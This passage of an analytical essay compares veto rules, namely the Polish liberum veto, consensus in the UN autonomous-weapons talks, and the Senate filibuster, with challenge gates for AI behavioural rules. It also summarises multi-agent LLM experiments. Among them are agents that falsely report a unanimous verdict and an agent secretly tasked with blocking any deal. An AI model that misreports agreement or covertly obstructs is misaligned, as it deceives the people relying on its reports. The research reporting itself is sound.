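One such reason was the time limit. All five sessions from 1738 to 1748 lasted about six weeks and passed nothing. In 1746 the opposition prolonged the debates until time had almost run out, and then protested against continuing by candlelight. An obstructor who could use up the session did not need a formal veto, because unfinished laws lapsed and extending the session required everyone's consent. By the end of the reign, obstructors no longer waited for time to run out, and the four sessions from 1758 to 1762 lasted between four and ten days.

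A deadline can therefore help obstructors as much as it hurts them. It limits delay only if running out of time leads to something other than the status quo.

### Many rules behind one gate

The quarrels that ended sessions often had little to do with the laws that were lost. The sessions of 1729 and 1730 failed over who should command the army, and the session of 1762 over whether a royal minister's son had obtained his noble rank legally. Any law on roads, coinage or weights and measures would have been lost along with those sessions.

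An AI developer would recreate this problem by putting a new version of its whole rulebook behind one gate. Suppose a revision contains 40 new rules, and each independently has a 3% chance of attracting a challenge that nobody can close. If the developer adopts the rules one by one, it can expect to adopt 97% of them. If it adopts them as a package, the chance that the package passes is 0.97^40, or about 30%, and if the package fails, the developer adopts none of the rules.

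Bundling also gives a holdout more to bargain with, because one challenge now blocks 40 rules. The video company from the ibuprofen example could use an objection to one sentence about medicines to hold up new rules on autonomous agents or users under 18.

Adopting every rule separately would also be a mistake. The rule for giving an ibuprofen dose is dangerous without the rule for asking the patient's age, so the developer should adopt both or neither. Bundling can also make agreement easier, since people who dislike one rule may accept it in return for another. A sensible compromise is to bundle only rules that depend on one another and let the rest go ahead separately. The early Polish parliament did something similar when it left disputed matters for its next session.

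### Buying one deputy

Someone using bribes to block a law needed only one deputy, whereas passing a law required winning over the whole parliament. If each of 200 deputies independently had a 99% chance of refusing a bribe, the chance that all would refuse would be only about 13%. The briber could also approach the deputies who were poor, angry or already dependent on a magnate first.

Foreign governments took advantage of this. By Jędruch's figures, Russia was responsible for eleven of the disruptions between 1697 and 1763, and Prussia and France for seven each. Perłakowski shows how they used existing grievances. In 1717 parliament had cut the powers of the hetmans, the commanders of the army. Russian and Prussian envoys won over the discontented hetmans and used a dispute about command of the foreign regiments to wreck the session of 1719–20. Russia was also behind the failure of the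 next two sessions.

The king could fight obstruction, but he had to win over every member. In 1724 Augustus II reached an agreement with the hetmans, and that year's session passed laws despite Russia's plans. The 1726 session succeeded partly because the Russian and Prussian envoys failed to cooperate. France later adopted a policy of breaking up every session held under a king from Augustus's family.

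Polish magnates used the veto for their own purposes. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, who had earlier supported reform, broke up a session that might have annulled their share in the division of a huge estate. Stanisław Poniatowski, the deputy who ended the 1762 session and became king two years later, belonged to their party.

The foreign powers mostly wanted nothing to change. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, calls Russia the veto's guardian, because fruitless sessions kept the Commonwealth from reforming itself. Like the video company, a challenger with this aim is hard to satisfy with better wording.

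### Ways around the veto

Nobles could avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a league for a stated purpose that decided by majority vote. A parliament that met under confederation rules also decided by majority. In 1696 a deputy broke up the session called after Sobieski's death, and a confederation revived it almost at once.

The largest reform of the period also avoided ordinary debate. Augustus II and a confederation of nobles who had risen against his Saxon troops negotiated for months, with each side approving every proposal. Parliament ratified the result in a single day, 1 February 1717. This session, which historians call the Silent Sejm, gave the army a permanent budget and restricted the hetmans. Perłakowski rejects the popular story that Russian soldiers surrounded the building and forbade anyone to speak, and regards the reform as a real compromise between the king and the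 nobles.

By the 1760s some reformers wanted to change the rule itself. Stanisław Konarski attacked the veto in a book of 1761 and, according to the Polish state's teaching site Zintegrowana Platforma Edukacyjna, was one of the first to call publicly for its abolition. In May 1764 Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged parliament to adopt majority voting. The reforms of 1764–1766 introduced majority votes only on matters that parliament classed as less important, including most taxes and economic laws. They also banned binding local instructions.

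In 1768, conservatives with foreign support wrote the veto into the Cardinal Laws, the Commonwealth's basic constitutional rules. Parliament abolished it in the Constitution of 3 May 1791, which introduced majority voting and required three quarters of the votes for the most important matters. A confederated session passed this constitution, so no single deputy could veto it. A developer that adopts a challenge gate should decide in advance how the gate can be changed, because those who benefit from obstruction will otherwise use the gate to protect their position.

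### What the veto protected

The nobles had some reason to value the veto. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, credits the Commonwealth's institutions with protecting nobles' freedom and property, accommodating religious diversity and limiting the king's discretion. Lewandowska-Malec adds that the threat from the crown was real. Several kings tried to have a successor chosen while they were still alive, which could have made the elected monarchy hereditary again. Deputies used the veto to block such constitutional changes.

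There is also a theoretical case for an individual veto. In *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, Li, Roland and Xie (2023) model societies in which groups fight over the government because whoever controls it can persecute the others. They find that when cohesion is low, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of fighting. This protection survives a turn towards autocracy only if the chief executive does not control which laws come up for decision.

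The veto in that model applies only to persecution, whereas a Polish deputy could also veto an army budget or a standard measure for grain. An AI developer could adopt the narrower veto by letting a single affected group block a rule that exposes its members to serious harm, while other challenges go to a vote or a ruling.

The evidence on religious peace is mixed. The nobles agreed on equal rights for different creeds in 1573, almost 80 years before Siciński's challenge, so the later form of the veto cannot have produced that agreement. Minorities did find the threat of obstruction useful. In 1650 Stanisław Chrząstowski, a Calvinist deputy, refused to discuss anything, including defence, until parliament dealt with the position of religious dissenters. The Silent Sejm, which followed an agreement the king and the confederates had already made, later restricted dissenters' rights.

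Any protection the veto gave went to nobles, since peasants had no deputies and therefore no standing. As the central state weakened, landlords could raise rents and tighten serfdom.

### Did the veto ruin the state?

Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned the Commonwealth in 1772, and by 1795 it had disappeared. McKenna, in *Liberty's Double-Edged Sword*, blames political leaders who cynically exploited the liberties they should have defended. The veto is an obvious possible cause of the collapse, but the state's decline might also have led to more vetoes.

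Rye prices allow a partial test. If rye is much more expensive in one city than in another, merchants have a reason to move grain until the gap is no larger than the cost of trading. A wide gap therefore suggests high trading costs, due to problems such as illegal tolls, unsafe roads or conflicting measures. In records for six Polish cities between 1505 and 1772, each extra day of a successful session was associated with price gaps about 0.7% smaller the following year, or about 35% smaller for a typical 50-day session. Laws that unified taxes and measures seem to account for some of the effect.

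Sessions failed whether rye was cheap or expensive, but they failed more often late in a king's reign, when the next royal election was near. This suggests that politics, rather than bad markets, caused the vetoes, and that trade suffered as a side effect.

After the 1660s, price gaps in Poland also widened compared with those between four cities in the Holy Roman Empire. This comparison is harder to interpret because the Empire's parliament began to sit permanently at about the same time. Poland had also just been through a Cossack uprising and wars with Russia and Sweden. The link between sessions and prices holds in peaceful years too, but war damage can last long into peacetime. On balance, the veto probably made the country poorer by stopping parliament from working.

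The veto's part in the partitions is less clear. Lewandowska-Malec points to wars, plague and the impoverishment of ordinary nobles, which left many of them dependent on magnates. The state's revenue began to fall behind its rivals' after the sixteenth century, probably before anyone used the veto to end a session. However, parliament's repeated failure to enlarge the army between 1738 and 1748 is evidence that the veto did matter. Perłakowski calls this decade the last chance for reform, and thinks Russian hostility may have been an even greater obstacle than domestic opposition.

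Without the veto, Russia would have had to use more expensive methods, which it had ready. In 1732 its envoy had orders to disrupt the session or, failing that, to organise a confederation against the king, and a year later a Russian army decided the royal election. In 1793 a confederated session at Grodno, where no single deputy could block a decision, approved the second partition under pressure from Russia and Prussia.

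## The talks on autonomous weapons: consensus among states

Since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have been discussing whether to write international rules for autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A rule forbidding such a weapon to attack a person until a human approves the target would be an AI behavioural rule addressed to governments. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 128-member treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a rule, much as one deputy could under the liberum veto.

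### What consensus means in this forum

Under consensus, states adopt a decision without a vote if none of them formally objects. The president of the meeting reads out the proposal, asks whether anyone objects, and declares it adopted if nobody does. Silence counts as consent, as under any challenge gate, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass and put its reservations on the record.

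The talks work by consensus, so they can adopt a measure only when no member state has an open objection. Any member state can object for any reason, and only that state can withdraw its objection. Observers such as the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups may speak but cannot block adoption.

*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement. Unlike many other international bodies, the CCW cannot settle a dispute by majority vote if consensus fails.

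A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government can avoid new legal obligations without a veto. The veto lets it stop other governments from making the rule in this forum. It may still want that power, because a treaty it never joined could stigmatise its weapons or deter buyers. But these harms are smaller than the ones Buchanan and Tullock had in mind when they defended near-unanimity. The kidney patients in the ibuprofen example have a better claim to a veto than a state has here, because they cannot opt out of one rule in a model's training.

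### Twelve years of talks

The first meeting, in May 2014, was informal. The members later set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any of them could attend, and in November 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. According to these, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

In December 2021 many states asked the CCW's Sixth Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia, the United States and India were among the opponents, and the conference agreed only that the expert group should work on possible measures. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the group's agenda, so the group had to hold informal discussions instead.

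In November 2023 the members gave the group until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both a treaty and a declaration. The group's chair gathered these elements into a "rolling text", a draft that changed from session to session. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate from this draft by September 2025. A year later all 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the coalition's director accuses the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

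The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Fifty states led by Ireland wanted the experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

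The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The successive mandates partly support his view, since the experts' task has grown from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. But Computer Weekly reported that in October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had called for a finished treaty by 2026. The states have now agreed to spend two more years on a text that may be voluntary.

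### Blocking an agenda

A meeting cannot formally start work until it has an agenda, so a state that blocks the agenda holds up every item on it. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold reports that Russia would agree to one only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and if a complaint from any member ended the whole slot.

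Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland replied that these conditions would amount to a veto over what observers say. The United States also objected to them, although it, like Russia, opposed a treaty mandate.

Russia then blocked the agenda on the opening day of the Review Conference in a dispute over observer rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference still took up autonomous weapons later in the week, and delegates worked on the text behind closed doors.

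An AI developer could avoid this problem by applying its challenge gate only to the final text of a rule and letting a chair or a simple majority settle procedure. If the gate also covers the timetable, the list of speakers and the order of business, a challenger can stop a rule without finding any fault in it.

### Bargaining over a verb

The mandate grew weaker over several days of bargaining. Løvold (2026) describes the successive versions in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

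| Time | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, and in later versions an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
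| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with no decision on its legal force |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

The 2023 mandate already used the words "consider and formulate", so Thursday's alternative would have left the experts' task roughly unchanged. At the end, Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other states dropped both.

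Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the public could not watch the drafting, so the account may be unfair to Russia and the United States in its details. News reports agree on the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, also attributes it to Russian objections that remained after an all-night session.

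The majority probably gave way because it had more to lose. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, and without a new one the talks would have had no forum. A state that wanted no treaty could accept that, so it could hold out longer. The conference adopted a new mandate by consensus, which a count of adopted proposals would record as a success even though the majority had given way. The share of proposals adopted is therefore a poor measure of how well a gate works.

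The concessions also did not prevent a later veto. Even if the experts produce a good text by 2028, any member can still refuse to make it a binding protocol.

### Obstruction or honest disagreement?

States disagree about whether new law is necessary. The United States prefers voluntary norms and national controls, and Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. That law forbids attacks on civilians whatever the weapon, and a badly drafted treaty could ban systems that would have reduced civilian casualties. Even the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that treaty supporters welcomed, recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

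Most states at the conference replied that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting in mind. The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This disagreement would pass any sensible validity test, and a state that objected to a treaty on these grounds would not be obstructing merely because it was in the minority.

In the fight over the agenda, by contrast, Russia obstructed the talks by holding them up over the European Union's speeches. It may have sincerely resented the speeches, but they had no bearing on whether a machine should choose its own targets, let alone on the clearance of old mines.

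Russia's refusal to accept "negotiate" is harder to classify. By that point the text no longer promised a binding result, so a belief that existing law is adequate does not fully explain the objection. Russia may have feared that the word would create an expectation of a treaty. Its chief delegate reportedly said the delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind, which could have been true, a bargaining tactic or both.

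Motives don't settle the question either. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes Russia and the United States as leading developers of AI weapons that want fewer restrictions, but a government can believe a legal argument that also suits its interests. It is more useful to ask what change would satisfy the challenger. The majority made repeated concessions on the mandate before Russia would agree, and the version Russia accepted no longer mentioned any restriction. This is good evidence that Russia objected to the whole project, whatever its reasons. A developer could ask anyone who challenges an AI rule the same question, as the drafting team did with the video company, and record the answer.

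### What a majority achieved at the UN

The UN General Assembly has 193 members and decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. It adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025.

| Vote in the full Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against | For |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Against | For |
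| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first of these resolutions on 1 November 2023 and the second on 5 November 2024, and the full Assembly adopted each by the end of that year despite opposition. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 text, while China, India, Israel and Ukraine abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In 2025 the United States and Israel joined the opponents, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The campaign coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support for another resolution in October 2026.

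However, the Assembly was not adopting rules for weapons, and its resolutions on the subject do not bind states. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that in 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York for the following year. These talks were open to states outside the CCW. In 2025 it called on the CCW's members to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", which sent the matter back to the forum where one state could block it.

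The majorities were large partly because the resolutions demanded little. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, far fewer than the 164 that had voted for the 2025 resolution. The large majorities are therefore not evidence that voting achieved in weeks what consensus had failed to achieve in twelve years.

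### Changing the forum

States can also leave a blocked forum and write a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their restrictions on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in December 1997, about 14 months later. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW's members had again failed to act. Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and others to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons.

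The General Assembly can also provide a forum. In 2017 a conference it convened adopted by majority vote a treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, but no state with nuclear weapons had joined, and 45 states voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution supporting it.

The United States, Russia and China also stayed outside the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The landmine ban still led most of the world's governments to give up the weapon, and the legal trade in it nearly disappeared. The ban's weakness became clear after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Members may stay in a ban only while they feel safe from a dangerous neighbour that has not accepted it.

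This problem could be worse for autonomous weapons, because the leading developers include the states most opposed to a treaty. A separate agreement could still restrain its members, limit sales to them and give campaigners a standard to hold others to. AI companies that wanted a common rule on weapons would face the same trade-off. They could adopt it without a company that refused, but some users would take their requests to that company.

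### Is it worth keeping the military powers in the room?

Supporters of consensus argue that rules on weapons achieve little unless the states that build the weapons take part, and that those states will leave a forum that can outvote them. Their best example is the CCW's 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. Members adopted it before armies had put these lasers into wide use, and the United States, Russia and China all joined.

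Critics reply that the military powers use their place in the talks to block any rule. The Guardian reported that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That leaves out a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, but the protocol mainly concerns clearing up after a war rather than which weapons armies may use. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI weapons, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement" in November 2026.

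The two views are compatible if consensus works mainly when the strongest states can give up a weapon without losing much military advantage. Blinding lasers had limited military value, whereas Russia and the United States are investing heavily in autonomy. With both states taking part, the talks have produced shared principles and an agreed definition, which a later treaty could use, but no binding limit on either state's conduct.

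A credible plan to negotiate elsewhere might make consensus work better, because a state that keeps blocking would lose its influence over the text. The threat would work best on governments that oppose parts of a treaty but want a say in its wording. A government content to stay outside any treaty would have no reason to give way.

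## An experiment in which six AI models each held a veto

The governments in the autonomous weapons talks had arms programmes to protect, so it is hard to tell how much of their deadlock the veto caused. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Spanish bank Santander gave a veto to each of six AI reviewers that had no such interests. The reviewers rejected every proposal.

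### Six specialists and six proposals

The proposals were designs for Byzantine consensus protocols, which let a network of computers agree on a result even when some of them break down or send false messages. Each design had to meet four hard constraints. It had to work as long as fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, keep the number of messages within a set bound, include complete proofs, and be explained within 500 words. All six designs were assumed to meet these constraints.

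Each of the six reviewers, which the study calls decision modules, held a veto and was instructed to judge one quality. They ran on only two underlying language models. Three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged novelty, correctness and simplicity. The other three used GPT-4 and judged resistance to attack, methods of proof and efficiency.

Each module answered a fixed questionnaire about each proposal, and its answers produced a score between 0 and 1. The module also recommended accepting or vetoing the proposal and listed any specific defects. The researchers then applied four decision rules to the same six proposals.

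| Decision rule | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Any veto rejects | 0 of 6 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| A protocol the modules designed | 2 of 6 |
| The same protocol after one revision | 3 of 6 |

Under the averaging rule, praise for a design's speed can make up for a weak proof, so no single complaint is decisive. The rule accepted all six proposals, but none was known to be defective, so accepting everything unread would have done equally well.

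### Deadlock with nobody obstructing

Every proposal drew at least one veto. Modules that judged proofs objected that the efficient designs had incomplete or badly structured formal arguments. Designs with clear proofs drew objections to how much computing and messaging they required, and designs with new mechanisms drew objections to their complexity.

Each module was following its instructions, not trying to block anything. But a design that improves in one respect often gets worse in another, and this panel had a specialist for every respect. Some deadlock is already to be expected when many parties can challenge a proposal, and dividing the work this way makes it more likely.

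A developer could easily assemble a similar panel for AI rules. For the ibuprofen rule, a safety reviewer might object to giving any dose, a helpfulness reviewer might object to the questions about age and kidney disease, and a plain-language reviewer might object to the length of the answer. An edit that satisfied one reviewer might well lead another to object.

The modules also applied a stricter test than Wicksell, who required only that a change leave everyone better off. Each module judged the designs by the criteria of its own speciality, and the procedure never required it to consider whether adopting a design would be better than having no protocol. Making that comparison might have prevented many of the vetoes.

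### The protocol the modules designed

After the six rejections, the researchers asked the modules to design a procedure together. It had to accept more proposals than the veto did, finish in a limited time, and not reduce to a single score threshold. The resulting procedure accepts a proposal only under five conditions.

1. No rival is better all round. A proposal fails if another scores at least as high with every module and higher with at least one.
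2. No module thinks it far worse than the best on offer. A module's "regret" is the highest score it gave any proposal minus the score it gave this one. The proposal fails if any module's regret exceeds a fixed bound.
3. Enough modules support it, meaning that they score it above a set level. The requirement relaxes from one round of discussion to the next.
4. No "constructive objection" remains unresolved.
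5. The proposal meets the other conditions before a fixed limit on rounds.

The fourth condition is that no valid challenge remains open. To be valid, a challenge must be a "constructive objection", meaning that it names a concrete technical defect, such as a missing case in a proof, and points to where the defect occurs in the proposal. Preferences alone do not count. A challenge closes if the module that filed it withdraws it or acknowledges a documented technical rebuttal.

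Either way, the challenger decides, so a module that has found a real but trivial defect can still veto a proposal by refusing to acknowledge any rebuttal. The limit on rounds guarantees a decision but does not remove this veto, because a proposal that has not passed by the last round is rejected. A module that prefers the status quo can therefore block a proposal just by waiting, as members of the Polish parliament could.

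The validity test still makes this veto narrower than the original one, because the challenger must find a defect and consider an answer to it. An honest module will often then withdraw the challenge. For technical proofs, software could check whether a rebuttal supplies the missing case, and de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz recommend using proof-checking software to replace or support the models' judgement. Such software could not, however, decide whether a question about kidney disease is too intrusive.

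The regret condition gives each module another veto, which it can use without stating a defect. Suppose the bound on regret is 0.4, five modules give a design 0.9, and the efficiency module gives it 0.4 after giving a rival 0.9. The design's average is about 0.82, but it fails because the efficiency module's regret is 0.5. Its drafters have no challenge to answer and can only try to raise that module's score.

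The first condition is better suited to choosing between rival designs than to compiling a rulebook. A developer wants to adopt every sound rule, so it should not drop a rule about medicines just because every reviewer scored a rule about citing sources higher.

The study gives no values for the regret bound, the support levels or the number of rounds, so readers cannot tell why each of the other four proposals failed. Its example reasons are better rivals, excessive regret and too little support, but not an unresolved challenge, so the remaining veto may never have decided an outcome in this run.

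### Revising the protocol

The modules next proposed changes to the protocol's numerical settings. A revision needed approval from at least four of the six modules, an external check that it preserved certain guarantees, a written record and a way to restore the old version. Five modules approved the revision, and the revised protocol accepted one more proposal than the original had, which the paper reports as a 50% increase.

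One module could therefore block a proposal but not a change to the protocol. This avoids the problem the Polish reformers faced, where the veto could be used to block changes to the veto itself. It also creates a risk that five modules will raise the regret bound, weakening the sixth module's protection without answering its concerns.

The paper makes narrow claims for these results. The researchers ran each rule once, and the models might have given different scores in a repeat run. They chose proposals that would provoke disagreement, so the six rejections are less surprising. The modules also designed and revised their protocol after seeing how the same six proposals had fared, so the rise from none to two to three does not show how the protocol would handle new proposals.

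The researchers did not test strategic behaviour either, so nobody knows how the protocol would perform with a module that behaved like the video company in the ibuprofen example. Consensus algorithms are also very different from behavioural rules. There is a definite answer to whether a protocol tolerates a given number of faults, whereas people can know all the facts about ibuprofen and still disagree about how cautious a model should be. *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its design for AI deliberation, which seeks unanimity on definitive problems but only graded agreement on policies.

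### Groups that never agree and groups that agree too easily

Other experiments suggest that giving agents a position to defend makes deadlock more likely. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), Ersoz gave twelve agents the personalities of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men* and required a unanimous verdict. Seventeen of 18 runs ended without one, although no agent had instructions to obstruct. Some of the characters are stubborn by design, but five of the six runs in which jurors had no assigned opening vote also ended without a verdict. The study had only three runs for each combination of model and instructions. Some agents also announced a unanimous verdict when there was none, which is a good reason to check any AI reviewer's report that a challenge is closed.

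Agents without characters to play can have the opposite problem and agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave each agent the initial answer of a real person who had discussed a logic puzzle in a group. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching AI groups did so in 85.2% of cases when the model ran in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. A lack of challenges from reviewers like these would be weak evidence that a rule was sound.

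AI agents can fail to agree even when they have nothing at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen models to settle on a number when no agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Only 41.6% of runs succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. With the larger of the two models tested, warning the agents that saboteurs might be present cut success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Warning AI reviewers about obstruction might similarly make honest reviewers harder to satisfy.

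### Unanimity compared with voting

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules, including unanimity, on questions with known answers, using groups of three agents running on Llama 3. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average than rules that required agents to converge on one answer on three reasoning tasks, but 2.8 points lower on three knowledge tests.

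The reasoning result is weaker than it looks because two thirds of the gap comes from a set of murder mysteries on which the small model failed to follow its instructions under the convergence rules. Without that set, the average gap is about 6.7 points, nearly all of it from a reading test. Agents also took an average of 1.42 rounds to converge and 3.38 to decide by voting, but they could not vote until after the third turn. Unanimity did have an advantage on reading questions that the text did not answer, where stricter agreement rules scored higher. A strict gate could similarly help when the right decision is to keep the status quo.

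*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise between unanimity and majority rule on questions of Japanese law. All three agents had to agree, but at the turn limit two were enough, so one holdout could not force a deadlock. With Qwen3-30B, the agents answered 88.5% of questions correctly under this rule and 84.8% under ranked voting. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 64.5% under this rule and 68.5% under ranked voting, and a single agent did better than either.

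A wrong answer in these tests harms every agent equally, but an AI rule can benefit most people while harming a few. *RoundTable* (2024) reports that agents in a simulated exchange economy achieved a total utility of 0.48 under unanimity and 0.80 under majority rule, but some agents can lose out even when the total is higher.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, measured whether majority and unanimous votes left any group worse off. Three agents running on GPT-4.1 each represented a group, and one of them chose the only plan put to a final vote. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 plans, and all 15 left some group worse off than if the vote had failed. Unanimity passed only two of 24, and both benefited every group. A plan that benefited every group was available in every game, but under unanimity the proposer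 put one to a vote only twice.

Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with a Qwen model, letting the group most at risk request a plan first. In one game, the groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group's agent requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, which represented the first group, instead offered 77, 33 and 71, and the second group's agent vetoed it. Anyone reading only the voting record would blame that agent for the failure, although the plan it requested would have given every group more points than a failed vote.

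The agent at risk made such a request in all 60 games, yet only six ended in a deal that benefited everyone. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31, which is about how many such deals would have been put to the vote if plans had been picked at random. This kind of failure is serious under a unanimity rule. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) uses a model of consensus to show that the member least willing to let a proposal pass limits what the group can adopt. When a challenger proposes wording, a developer could require the drafters to consider it alongside their own. This would help the kidney patients, who want a better rule, but the video company would probably use it to ask for its advertisement.

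### One agent that wants no deal

An obstructor can succeed even without a veto. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any deal. A deal needed only four votes, and every game contained one that the four honest agents could accept and pass by themselves. The agents kept scores of how much they trusted one another. Without advice on using these scores, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast failed to reach a deal in 47.0% to 64.5% of games, depending on the set-up.

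The honest agents usually knew who the obstructor was. In the main set-up, they gave it the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But some of them were hard bargainers who held out for better terms, and one such refusal plus the obstructor's was enough to block a deal. Honest agents also sometimes voted against a deal because they took the obstructor's expected refusal as proof that the deal would fail.

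Explicit advice on using the trust scores raised Grok's rate of agreement by up to 23 points compared with keeping no scores, but helped Gemini much less. The choice of model mattered even more. In the main set-up, groups running on DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal in 94.5% of games without any trust scores, despite the obstructor. Requiring four votes out of five can therefore work well when the honest members are willing to settle, but if one of them holds out, the obstructor can again block a deal.

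## The US Senate: debate that only a supermajority can close

In the US Senate, senators can filibuster a bill, which means preventing a final vote by refusing to let debate end. This works like a challenge to the bill that stays open until they give up or 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it. Forty-one senators can therefore block a bill, and a single senator can delay one. Any senator can do this without giving a reason, because no one tests whether the objection is valid.

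The Senate has no rules specifically about filibusters. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that they are possible because the rules set no general limit on the length of speeches and give a simple majority no way to end debate and bring a bill to a vote on passage. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, so delay favours the status quo, as it did in the Polish parliament.

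### How 60 senators close a debate

The procedure for ending a debate is called cloture. The Senate created it in 1917, and for an ordinary bill it now has five steps.

1. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end the debate and present it while the bill is before the Senate.
2. The motion waits until the second day of session afterwards, so a motion filed on Monday comes up on Wednesday.
3. The senators vote. At least 60 must be in favour, and staying away has the same effect as voting no.
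4. If the motion succeeds, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the bill. Each senator may speak for an hour at most, and amendments must be relevant and filed in advance.
5. The Senate votes on the bill itself, which needs only a simple majority.

Before 1979, the rules limited speeches after cloture but not the time spent on amendments and roll calls, which senators used to keep obstructing. The Senate capped the whole post-cloture period at 100 hours in 1979 and cut the cap to 30 hours in 1985.

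Opponents can usually make the Senate go through all this twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. If they use every hour, and the Senate sits eight hours a day for five days a week, the two rounds take two weeks, even for a bill with 99 supporters. According to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026), a bill on college athletes' rights needed three successful cloture votes, even though at least 70 senators voted in favour each time. It passed by 77 to 22 on 28 September 2026, 13 days after the first cloture vote.

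### Holds, and the floor time for 48 nominees

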